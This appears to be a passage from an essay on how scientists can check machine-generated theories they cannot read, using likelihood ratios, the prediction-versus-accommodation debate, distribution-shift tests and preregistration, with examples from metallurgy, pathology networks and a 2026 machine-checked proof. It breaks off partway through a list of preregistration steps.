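# Checking machine-generated scientific theories that no one can follow

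## What it means to check a theory from the outside

A machine-generated theory is a hypothesis, formula or trained predictive model that a computer system produces and people offer as an account of some part of the world. Computers have produced such theories for about half a century. At Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s, the DENDRAL project wrote programs that worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting those measurements. Chemists could read the programs' output, as King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

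Many of today's machine-generated theories are uninspectable, meaning that people cannot follow their internal reasoning or structure well enough to judge them by reading them. King observes that deep neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that scientists have traditionally favoured, and language models now produce arguments too long for anyone to read. To decide whether to rely on an uninspectable theory, scientists need outside checks, which are tests that use only the theory's predictions about observations or its fit with known results, and ignore how it reaches them.

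Scientists have always compared predictions with measurements, but they have normally understood the theory they were testing and used that understanding to choose the test and interpret the result. When no one can follow a theory, scientists can still test its predictions, but those tests are weaker.

### Three kinds of machine-generated theory

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a particular function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians can easily read that claim, but the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A day later, the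 Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas. The code is too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

In this case, people can read the claim but cannot follow the derivation. A case closer to physics came the same autumn, when OpenAI announced that a model had put part of Yang-Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, on a rigorous footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result because of its computer-checked version. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. Mathematicians can use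 a program to check a formal proof line by line, but empirical science has no such program for checking a language model's readable hypothesis about a disease or a metal when nobody can follow the reasoning behind it.

BACON, a program that Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues described in 1987, searched for formulas by looking for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant. To find Kepler's third law of planetary motion, it starts with each planet's distance from the Sun, $D$, and the time the planet takes to complete one orbit, $P$. The two rise together, so the program tries the ratio $D/P$. That ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. This rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies those two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet. King notes that this method is still used, now under the name symbolic regression,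 with far more computing power and with deep learning to guide the search.

Anyone can read the formula $D^3/P^2$, but it doesn't show why it holds or how many rival formulas the search discarded. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) accepts a machine whose workings are hidden if it produces readable formulas, since scientists do not submit measurements of their brain activity along with a paper. But it adds that an expression such as $x = y \cdot z$ is not a scientific theory until someone specifies what the letters stand for, and at least some of them must stand for things people can measure. A search that uses quantities constructed by another program could return a very short formula that fails this condition.

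When a trained network is itself the theory, there is no separate statement to read. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its public database holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold 3 extended the approach to proteins bound to other molecules. A person with access to such a network can print every number in it, but the printout would not explain how sequence is related to structure. Kaiser and colleagues borrow the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for doubt about whether the functions inside the network correspond to anything real. Sullivan distinguishes it from harmless ignorance. A program can compute a factorial with a loop or by calling itself repeatedly, and a scientist who needs the factorial has no reason to care which. But it does matter to a biologist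 whether a network has picked up the physics of folding or a resemblance among known proteins.

These gaps may not be permanent. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof at the undigested end. Two days after the release, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had a 265-page working guide that reduced the Riemann Hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of them fully proved in the guide yet. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that a team had compressed the code to about 76,000 lines by the end of the month. Whether a theory is "uninspectable" therefore depends on what people can follow at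 a given date. Outside checks matter most until people can follow the theory, which may take a week or may never happen.

### Five jobs that reading a theory does

In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page machine-written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Few mathematicians doubted it, but they learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper does not explain which parts are important, which are routine or how one idea leads to another. Jeannot (2026) argues in *The Industrialization of Research* that across the sciences, a readable theory lets scientists find errors, extend the theory, connect findings across fields and know when it fails.

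Five of the things a reader does bear directly on testing, and a small theory from metallurgy is enough to show them. Most metals consist of tiny crystals, or grains. The Hall-Petch relation, a textbook rule, gives the stress $\sigma_y$ at which a metal starts to deform for good as

$$\sigma_y = \sigma_0 + \frac{k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the average width of a grain and $\sigma_0$ and $k$ are constants for each metal. Smaller grains make a stronger metal.

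A reader can see which parts of a simple formula were fitted to data. In the Hall–Petch rule, which relates a metal's strength to its grain size, metallurgists get $\sigma_0$ and $k$ by measuring samples. Two samples with different grain sizes will always fit, because two points fix a straight line, so testing the rule takes at least a third. In a trained network, fitting sets nearly every number, often millions of them, and a reader can't tell by inspecting them whether the network has learned a general regularity or memorised particular cases.

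Reading a theory also helps to find which assumption is wrong when a test fails. Suppose a sample turns out weaker than the relation predicts. The prediction relied on the formula and on auxiliary assumptions, which are claims about instruments, conditions or background facts, such as that the microscope gave the right grain size and that the test ran at the temperature for which $k$ holds. Metallurgists can also consult the usual explanation of the formula, which is that line defects in the crystal, called dislocations, pile up at the edges of grains, and a wide grain holds a longer pile-up than a narrow one. Metals with grains around ten nanometres wide do often come out weaker than the formula predicts, and the explanation suggests that this is because the grains have no room for a pile-up. If an opaque model gets the same sample wrong, its users know that the number is wrong but have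 no explanation to help them find the cause.

Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. If two laboratories calculate the same strength for a new alloy but both took $k$ from the same handbook, the second calculation adds very little to the first, and anyone who reads both papers will see that. Two networks may likewise have learned from the same measurements. Readers can't find this out from the networks' internal numbers, but the training records could reveal it if the developers publish them.

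A reader who can follow a theory can also see when one quantity explains several kinds of fact. The density of dislocations in a metal wire helps explain why the wire gets harder to bend after a first bending, why its electrical resistance rises slightly, and why it releases stored energy when heated later. All three calculations use the same quantity with the same value. A network that predicts hardness, resistance and heat correctly may contain one such quantity or a separate ad hoc rule for each.

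Finally, a reader can work out what a theory implies in limiting cases, where an older, well-tested result should reappear or the theory must fail. As $d$ grows, the second term of the relation shrinks away and leaves $\sigma_0$, the resistance of the crystal itself. As $d$ approaches zero, the formula gives infinite strength, which is impossible, so a reader can tell without an experiment that the formula must fail at some small $d$. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks based their definition of an intelligible theory on this ability to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, credit the idea with helping to inspire a program that represents quantum-optics experiments as graphs, so that physicists can apply a machine's solution to new cases. Without such a translation, the users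 of a network can only run it. They can do so many times with little effort, which helps somewhat, but each run gives the result for only one input.

### How much a passed test is worth

The likelihood ratio measures the weight of a test result. It is the probability of the result if the theory is right, divided by the probability of the same result if the theory is wrong:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

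A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence for or against the theory. To use the ratio, a checker converts the prior probability that the theory is right into odds, multiplies those odds by the ratio, and converts the product back into a probability.

Suppose a model that no one can inspect predicts whether a given alloy will crack under a given load. Before any test, its users give it a 5% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 19. If the model is right, each prediction is correct with probability 0.9. If it is wrong, that probability is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. The model makes ten predictions, and all are correct. The probability of this result is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, if the model is right, and $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, if it is wrong. The ratio is $(0.9/0.5)^{10} \approx 357$. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives almost 19 to 1, which is a posterior probability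 of about 95% that the model is right.

Misses cost a good deal, because each multiplies the ratio by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$:

| Correct calls out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 95% |
| 9 | 40 | 68% |
| 8 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2.5% |

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are less certain, especially the 0.5, which assumes that a wrong model does no better than a coin flip. A wrong model might get 80% of calls right by picking up a crude regularity, such as that mixtures with a lot of one element tend to crack. Ten correct calls would then give a ratio of $(0.9/0.8)^{10} \approx 3.2$ and a posterior of about 15%. The ten alloys may also be so alike that one correct call nearly guarantees the other nine. In the extreme case, they count as a single call, with a ratio of 1.8 and a posterior below 9%. If the system had memorized the ten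 results from its training data, it would pass whether it was right or wrong, and the posterior would stay at 5%.

Scientists who can read a theory estimate these numbers from its content. They see what a crude version of the theory would get right and which test cases repeat one another, and they raise the prior if the mechanism is plausible. Users of a model they can't inspect have to get the same numbers from other evidence, such as how a simple rival model does on the same ten alloys, or the record of earlier models of the same type.

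### Three conclusions a check might support

The example doesn't specify what it means for the model to be "right". A run of correct predictions might be evidence that the model predicts well in the range where people tested it. It might also support the stronger claim that the model will predict well outside that range, for alloys with other elements or at other temperatures. Or it might be evidence that the model's account is true, for instance that cracks start in the places it describes.

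The ten correct calls support the claim that the model works for the tested family more strongly than the claim that it works for all alloys. The prior 5% could consist of a 1% chance that it works for all alloys and a 4% chance that it works only for the tested family and is no better than a coin toss elsewhere. Under either possibility, the probability of ten correct calls within the family is 35%, so the test leaves the odds between them at 4 to 1. After ten successes, the chance that the model works for the tested family is 95%, as before, but the chance that it works for all alloys is 19%.

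Jeannot compares opaque theories to chess engines, whose moves players trust because the engines win. That trust comes easily in chess because every future game will have the same board and rules as past games. Most sciences have no guarantee that conditions will stay the same. Kaiser and colleagues use the term "regularity assumption" for the belief that a theory will apply in other places and in the future as it does here and now, and they note that scientists mostly leave this assumption unstated. If scientists can read a theory, they can at least ask which of its terms would change under new conditions.

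As for truth, no amount of testing can favor one of two accounts that give the same predictions in every feasible test, because their likelihood ratio stays at 1. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether predictive success is a reason to believe in the unobserved things a theory describes. Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle-physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would satisfy anyone who wanted only predictions, inside or outside the tested range, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at them. With a trained network, the first difficulty is finding the account whose truth is in question. AlphaFold 2 outputs the shape of a folded protein. How the chain gets into that shape is, as the chemist Alan Fersht remarked, a different type of challenge, and the network makes no predictions about it that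 could be true or false.

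## Novel prediction and fitting known data

If the alloy model had memorised its ten results from its training data, philosophers would call its success accommodation, which means that a theory fits data its makers used to build it. A theory makes a novel prediction when it fits data its makers did not use. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when it accommodated it.

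William Whewell argued in the 1840s that predicting new results supports a theory more than fitting known ones, because a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should carry little weight with scientists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts. The dispute bears on neural networks because a large network can fit almost any training data.

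### Three kinds of novelty, and Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of this excess for decades when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915. Whether his result counts as a novel prediction depends on what "novel" means.

Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a fact as novel for a theory only if nobody knew it when the theorist constructed the theory. Mercury's excess fails this test, because astronomers knew of it before Einstein constructed general relativity. But the date of a discovery seems to have little to do with how well it supports a theory, so Elie Zahar and John Worrall proposed use-novelty, which requires only that the theorist did not use the fact to build the theory. Zahar held that Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit, but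 Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field* that historians of physics have contested this. Alan Musgrave instead counted a fact as novel if the best rival theory does not imply it. Mercury's excess passes that test, because Newtonian mechanics has no straightforward way to produce it.

Use-novelty is hard to establish for a human theorist, who may have been guided by a fact without noticing. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin also objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether the theory is any good. Both difficulties are less serious for a trained network, because its training records show whether a given alloy was in the training data. Outsiders still need access to those records, and they need to know that the developers did not choose the network for its score on the supposedly unused data. Choosing it that way is a form of data leakage, in which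 information about the test results reaches the system under test.

Musgrave's test corresponds to part of the likelihood ratio, because results that a simple rule of thumb also predicts correctly cannot favour the alloy model over the rule, no matter how new the alloys are.

Worrall later tied use-novelty to free parameters, the quantities that a theory leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not give the wavelength of sodium's yellow light. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits, but those bands then support the theory with that wavelength only for someone who already has reason to think that light is a wave. If this version of the theory also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that pattern supports the wave theory itself. Training sets nearly every number in a network, much as the two-slit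 bands set the wavelength, so by Worrall's standard a network's fit to its training data is almost no reason to believe that it has found a real regularity.

### Is prediction better in itself?

Some philosophers have held that data never support a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere's reason was that such data had no chance of refuting the theory. Deborah Mayo answered with a counterexample. If a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores and hypothesizes that the average is that number, the scores establish her hypothesis beyond doubt, even though she built it from them. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that on Giere's view, revising a well-tested theory to fit one more result would leave the revised theory with no support, while the less accurate original kept all of its support.

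Strong predictivism, a more moderate view, holds that accommodated data give a theory some support but that predicted data give it more, simply because they were predicted. Dellsén objects that standard accounts of evidence don't refer to how a hypothesis originated, so it is mysterious why its origin should matter. Most philosophers in the debate now defend weak predictivism, on which a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory or in how people arrived at it, though they disagree about what that merit is.

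### Maher's coin tosses

One subject watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reports the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. A second subject predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also ending with heads, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. Both subjects have asserted the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support them. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, reports that people he asked nevertheless gave the first subject's final prediction a probability of about one half and the second subject's a probability near one.

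Maher's explanation is that the correct calls are evidence about the second subject's method. Cut down to 20 tosses, his argument rests on four premises:

1. A method for calling tosses is either completely reliable or no better than chance.
2. Nobody knows beforehand which it is. Here the prior probability that it is reliable is 1 in 1,000.
3. A method that is no better than chance gets each unseen toss right with probability one half, whatever tosses came before.
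4. Showing someone the earlier tosses is not in itself evidence about whether that person's method is reliable.

If the method is reliable, the probability of 20 correct calls is 1. If it is random, the probability is $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. The posterior probability that the method is reliable is therefore

$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times (1/2)^{20}} \approx 99.9\%$$

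Ten correct calls would raise the probability that the method is reliable to only 51%, and fifteen would raise it to 97%. The subject who reads back 20 recorded tosses would get them right whether or not the method was reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.1%. That subject's next call has a 50.05% chance of being right, compared with more than 99.9% for the subject who predicted the tosses. Maher chose the all-or-nothing premise to keep the mathematics simple, and he later showed that the result holds for methods with any degree of reliability.

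Nobody in the example knows how the successful subject does it, so the argument applies unchanged to a network that no one can follow. It supports both the theory and the system that produced it.

Maher found the same reasoning in the history of chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of 62 elements and described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical. They thought that looking for patterns among the elements was little better than guesswork, and when John Newlands presented a pattern in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. Then chemists found gallium, and later scandium, two of the three elements Mendeleev had described. They became much more confident that the third existed, although the number of known elements supporting the table had grown only from 62 to 64. Maher argues that the two successes made Mendeleev's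 method credible.

The calculation assumes that one subject made one set of calls. Eric Barnes imagined a large community of people who all call coin tosses. Someone there who gets every toss right looks more like a lottery winner than an expert. A computer can easily simulate such a community. If a program generates a million random sequences of 20 calls, there is about a 61% chance that at least one matches all 20 tosses. A developer who reports only that sequence has accommodated the data by selection. Checkers therefore need to know how many candidate theories a system tried, and they could not learn this from the winning theory even if they could read it.

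Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both subjects expect the alternation to continue. There is then little reason to trust the predictor more than the accommodator. Lange concludes that prediction itself was not the reason to trust the predictor more in Maher's example. The recorded tosses in that example appear unrelated, and a long run of correct predictions suggests that something connects them. Worrall (2013), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, rejects both Maher's and Lange's explanations. He argues that his own account explains both examples, and that whether the theory or the data came first has no scientific significance.

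In Lange's version, readers can see for themselves that the 99 recorded tosses alternate, so they don't need a prediction to discover the pattern. If a network has found a regularity that people cannot recognise, the old data it fits look as random to them as the sequence in Maher's example, and they have to rely on the network's predictions.

### Faults that prediction can reveal

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggests that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theory is overfitted if it matches the errors in the measurements as well as the underlying regularity. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, including points misplaced by measurement error, but it will predict new points badly.

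With simple curves, statisticians can check for this without making any new predictions. The Akaike Information Criterion estimates how well a family of curves will predict from its fit and from $k$, the number of adjustable quantities:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best curve in the family}) - k$$

Suppose the best straight line, with two adjustable quantities, gives a log probability of −12, and a wavy curve with ten gives −7. The curve fits better, but subtracting one for each adjustable quantity gives it a score of −17 and the line −14, so the line should predict better. Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. One builds her theory on an initial portion of the data and predicts the rest, while the other builds hers on all the data. They argue that if both theories have known scores, an evaluator doesn't need to know which scientist made predictions. The predictor's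 success matters when the evaluator does not know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them.

The formula helps little with a large network. Douglas and Magnus note that it depends on assumptions it cannot establish, and networks with millions of adjustable numbers often predict well, which one would not expect from $k$ alone. They also recall the philosopher Paul Churchland's example of a network that learns to tell rocks from naval mines by their sonar echoes. If the network has too much internal structure, it can memorize the right answer for each training echo, and it will then fail on new ones. Testing it on new echoes reveals this fault even if nobody can find it in the network's numbers.

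Peter Lipton worried about a different fault, fudging, in which scientists force a theory to fit a known result. Chemists once held that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, which fitted the result but clashed with their other beliefs about matter. Scientists are poor judges of whether their own repairs are forced, and Lipton argued that others can take a successful prediction as a sign that nobody fudged the theory to fit that result. Readers can usually spot a repair as crude as negative weight, but a network may contain thousands of equally arbitrary adjustments that no one would recognise.

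Roger White compared the theorist to an archer. A hit suggests that the archer can aim if the target was already there, but not if someone painted it around the arrow afterwards. Similarly, when a theory fits data it was not designed to fit, that is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. White thinks this gives prediction some value even for a scientist who has read the theory and knows all the evidence, because nobody fully knows how reliable their own instruments and standards of judgement are.

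### When no one can read the theory

If prediction matters because it reveals faults that a reader might miss, it should matter more when nobody can read the theory at all. Stated in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A successful novel prediction is evidence that a theory is free of hidden faults, such as overfitting, or that the method behind it is reliable.
2. The more directly people can check for those faults, the less a prediction adds.
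3. Nobody can check for them by reading an uninspectable theory.
4. No other source of information fully makes up for the lack of reading.

Weak predictivists argue that prediction is a sign of a theory's hidden merits, and Hitchcock and Sober's treatment of known scores supports the view that prediction adds less when people can check those merits directly. Douglas and Magnus come closest to the whole argument. They hold that a theory's structure is rarely transparent while scientists are still working on it, and that prediction is most valuable when that structure is obscure. But they are writing about human theories. The application to machine-generated theories is a reconstruction, and so is the premise that nothing else makes up for being unable to read the theory. That premise is the easiest to doubt, because training records, comparisons with simple models and the track record of earlier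 systems can all supply part of what a reader would have found.

Prediction "matters more" for an unreadable theory in the sense that passing a test raises confidence in it by more. Suppose that reading a formula leaves a 5% chance that it is badly overfitted, while for an unreadable network the chance is 50%. Suppose also that a sound theory passes a certain prediction test with probability 0.9 and an overfitted one with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 9 in both cases. A pass then raises the probability that the formula is sound from 95% to 99.4%, and the probability that the network is sound from 50% to 90%. Even after this larger increase, the network's users are less confident than the formula's readers were before the test.

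The tests a network passes may also have a lower likelihood ratio than those a formula passes, because someone who can read a formula can choose a test that an overfitted version would probably fail. The network's users have to guess which ones would do that, so they may need to run more tests.

John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before they have the data usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason gives the hypothesis its extra support. Colin Howson later put the point in terms of probability. Suppose two general theories each have a prior probability of 10%. One implies a particular result. The other has a free parameter with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives the result, so the version with that value has a prior of 1%. The first theory is ten times as probable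 as the fitted version of the second both before and after the result comes in.

For readable theories, this is a good reason to look at the priors and ignore the history. But nobody knows a network's priors well enough to do that. Its parameters can be set in an enormous number of ways, many of which give the same predictions, and there is no obvious way to assign a prior probability to the setting that training found. Keynes also dismissed the lucky guess too quickly. Maher's calculation shows that after a long enough run of correct predictions, it is improbable that the predictor was guessing.

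Historical evidence gives predictivism only limited support. The historian Stephen Brush examined how scientists received the bending of starlight in general relativity, Hannes Alfvén's theories of plasma in space, and the revival of the big bang theory. He concluded that they gave no special weight to results that came after the theory. He found that scientists did give such results special weight in Mendeleev's case, but Worrall and the chemist and philosopher Eric Scerri dispute this. Douglas and Magnus observe that striking predictions and elegant accommodations often arrived together, which makes it hard to tell which persuaded people. All of these scientists could follow the theories they were judging, so Brush's cases are a poor guide to how people should judge theories they can't follow.

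Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because scientists who can choose a hypothesis to fit data they have already collected have less motive to invent or adjust data than scientists who start with a hypothesis. Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance predicted that yellow peas would outnumber green ones by 3 to 1, and he reported 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher found Mendel's results as a whole so close to the predictions that he believed someone had falsified most of the results. Dellsén cites a review of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

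To see how much this might matter, suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 80% if the reported data are accurate and 20% if they are not. If people are 99% sure of accommodated data and 95% sure of predicted data, the hypothesis has a probability of 79.4% when the data are accommodated and 77% when they are predicted. Dellsén thinks that the advantages of prediction and accommodation usually occur together and that there is no obvious way to tell which is greater, so scientists might as well treat the two as equal for most practical purposes.

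A company that sells a predictive model has a motive to report good results. But Dellsén's advantage depends on doubt about whether the data were honestly collected and reported, and people can reduce that doubt without understanding the model. If a laboratory with no stake in the outcome makes the measurements, the motive for fraud largely disappears and the benefits of prediction remain. Preregistration gives further protection, because the developers publish the prediction and its pass mark before anyone knows the result.

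### Unseen data and familiar patterns

Every correct answer a network gives outside its training data is a novel prediction by the standard of use-novelty. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that this standard is far too easy to meet.

They trained an image-recognition network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The training data were small patches of stained tissue from one Dutch hospital, half of them cancerous, labeled using pathologists' annotations. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen cancerous patch higher than a randomly chosen cancer-free one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network would reach 1. The average AUC over five training runs was 0.98 on slides from the same hospital that they had kept out of training,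 and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

The network was not trained on any of these patches, but Pizzochero and Ratti deny that its correct answers at the first hospital were predictions. They argue that training selects a network for how well it captures patterns, not for its answers to individual cases. They follow Daniel Dennett, for whom a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full list. Slides from the first hospital share two groups of patterns, one from its staining methods and one from cancer. A slide from that hospital that was not used in training also contains both groups. Because training selected the network on both, they call a correct answer on such a slide a pure accommodation.

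A slide from the second hospital has the same cancer patterns as the training slides but different staining patterns, so a correct answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction. If a slide shared no patterns with the training data, a correct answer would be pure prediction, but it would also be luck, because nothing in the training could have produced it.

To place answers between these extremes, Pizzochero and Ratti devised a prediction score. A network turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers, $z(x)$, which they scale to length one. The score is the average distance from a new input to the $k$ training inputs closest to it, divided by the largest distance possible:

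$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert z(x) - z(x_j) \rVert$$

A score of 0 with $k=1$ means the network represents the new input exactly as it represents some training input. A score of 1 means the new input has nothing in common with any of them.

At the second hospital, correct answers had a median score of 0.11 with ten neighbours, and nine in ten scored below 0.21. Wrong answers had a median of 0.19. Among correct answers, the network was less confident when the score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The network therefore tended to fail on the inputs where a correct prediction would have been most impressive.

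Pizzochero and Ratti then tested ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter model that Meta developed to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that were added to a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in. Among its 5,583 correct answers, the median score rose from 0.16 with one neighbour to 0.22 with a thousand. The full training set was too large to use, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. A larger sample could only have lowered the scores. They conclude that most successful outputs of trained models, including models in serious scientific use, lean strongly towards accommodation.

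They don't deny that such a model can contribute something new. It may connect inputs to outputs that science had not connected, compete with an existing theory, or do that theory's job more accurately. But the new contribution in these cases is the connection as a whole, and any single correct answer may still be an accommodation.

### Is their criterion too strict?

The score has a weakness as a measure of novelty because it depends on how the network represents inputs. The classifier computes its answer directly from that representation, so an input that it confidently classifies as cancerous will tend to lie near the training patches that it classifies as cancerous, even if they look very different under a microscope. Correct and confident answers therefore get low scores partly because of how the score works. Newton's theory would also place a falling apple and the Moon close together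 on a similar scale, because it represents both by the same few quantities, and physicists count that resemblance among the theory's achievements.

Pizzochero and Ratti's own figures raise the same doubt. At the second hospital, the median score for correct answers was 0.10 with one neighbour and 0.19 with a thousand. At the first, the medians were 0.10 and 0.18. They read this as a sign that the second hospital's answers are mostly accommodation, but it may also mean that the score is barely affected by the change of hospital. They also say that the score is only for comparing outputs, since no real output reaches either extreme. Without a baseline, such as the scores for scrambled protein sequences, a median of 0.17 does not show that accommodation predominates.

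The idea behind the score might also make most of science count as accommodation. Einstein predicted that gravity bends starlight, but he already had plenty of data about gravity. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that he chose general relativity partly for principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and that part of the prediction rested on these principles. This answer would not apply to a formula that a program finds by search. If BACON had derived $D^3/P^2$ from the six planets that Kepler knew, the formula would also have fitted Uranus, which nobody discovered until 1781. Their criterion would count this as accommodation, since Uranus's orbit shows the same pattern as the other six, but most astronomers would call it a successful prediction.

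Their suspicion has some basis, though. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the spacing of the planets, also had no explanation behind it. It gave nearly the right distance for Uranus and pointed to the asteroid belt, but it put Neptune at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The true figure is about 30. Kepler's formula holds for Neptune too, but nobody could have known from Uranus alone which of the two formulas would keep working.

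The criterion is too strict for judging whether a network will work at the hospital that supplied its training slides, but about right for judging whether it will work anywhere else. A network that had memorised its training patches one by one would fail on unused slides from the same hospital, so success on those slides is real evidence that the network will work there. Calling that success pure accommodation, as if the network had repeated a stored answer, ignores this evidence. But the same success is very weak evidence that the network will work elsewhere.

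### Testing under a distribution shift

If trained models never make pure predictions, predictivists must either conclude that the models lack strong support or find another source for it. Pizzochero and Ratti look for that support in distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data used to train a model and the data used to test it. The more an input differs from the training data, the more a correct answer should count in the model's favor.

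The two hospitals show why this can work. Suppose the network detects either tumour cells or some quirk of staining that happened to go with tumours at the first hospital. Both would produce a high AUC there, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. At the second hospital the quirk is absent or has a different meaning, so the AUC of a network that relied on it should fall towards 0.5. The AUC there was 0.94, which is strong evidence against the quirk explanation. However, the network ranked about 6% of pairs wrongly at the second hospital, up from about 2% at the first.

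The 34,904 patches make the test look larger than it was, because they all came from ten slides and patches from the same slide have much in common. The margins of error that Pizzochero and Ratti report, 0.02 and 0.01, measure only how much the results varied between training runs. The test covered only one new hospital, so it can't be used to estimate how much results would vary between hospitals.

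A shift also tests only what it changes. If both hospitals had used the same model of scanner, a network that relied on some effect of the scanner would have passed. To choose a useful shift, people have to think of things other than cancer that could produce the right answers, which requires knowing about stains and scanners but not understanding the network. Knowledge of the subject can therefore replace some of what a reader would have learned from the theory, as long as someone thinks of the right alternative explanation.

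Even when data come from a shifted source, they must still be data that nobody used to build the model. If the developers had also trained the network on the second hospital's slides, its success there would no longer test whether it could cope with unfamiliar staining. The philosopher Mario Alai already had a concept close to this combination of shift and novelty. He calls a result functionally novel if the theorist did not need it to build the theory, if it was improbable beforehand, and if it differs in kind from the data the theorist used. The last two conditions come in degrees. By that standard, the second hospital's slides are moderately novel and the first hospital's unused slides are hardly novel, and there is no need to deny that trained models predict.

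Darrell Rowbottom and colleagues had argued that a network's novel successes would be miraculous unless it captured something true about its target. Pizzochero and Ratti see no miracle, because training selected the network on the same patterns that brought it success. That explanation seems incomplete. Features peculiar to the first hospital could have served the network just as well during training, so its success at the second hospital is a reason to think that it relied mainly on features the two hospitals share. The AUC cannot show whether those are the features that pathologists recognise as cancer.

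## Preregistered, blind and backtested predictions

Pizzochero and Ratti already had the right answer for every patch from the second hospital when they ran their network on it. That does no harm if they reported whatever result they got, and nothing suggests they didn't, but readers have to trust them. Preregistration reduces the need for that trust because the developers publish the prediction and its pass mark in advance.

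Publishing a readable theory partly preregisters its predictions. Anyone who has the formula $D^3/P^2$ can calculate the orbit of a newly found planet, and the formula's author can't claim afterwards that it predicted something else. If the theory is a trained network, outsiders can learn what it predicts only by running it, and its predictions may change when the developers update the software. A language model may give different answers to the same question even without an update. The public record therefore has to contain more than it would for a readable theory.

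### Registering a machine's predictions

For the alloy model, the developers and the people checking it would go through seven steps:

1. Freeze the model. The developers save the exact version, including every number in the network. For a language model, they also save the prompt, the settings and the list of tools it can use. They can keep all this private and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files that would almost certainly come out differently if anyone changed them. This prevents the developers from quietly retraining the model once results arrive.
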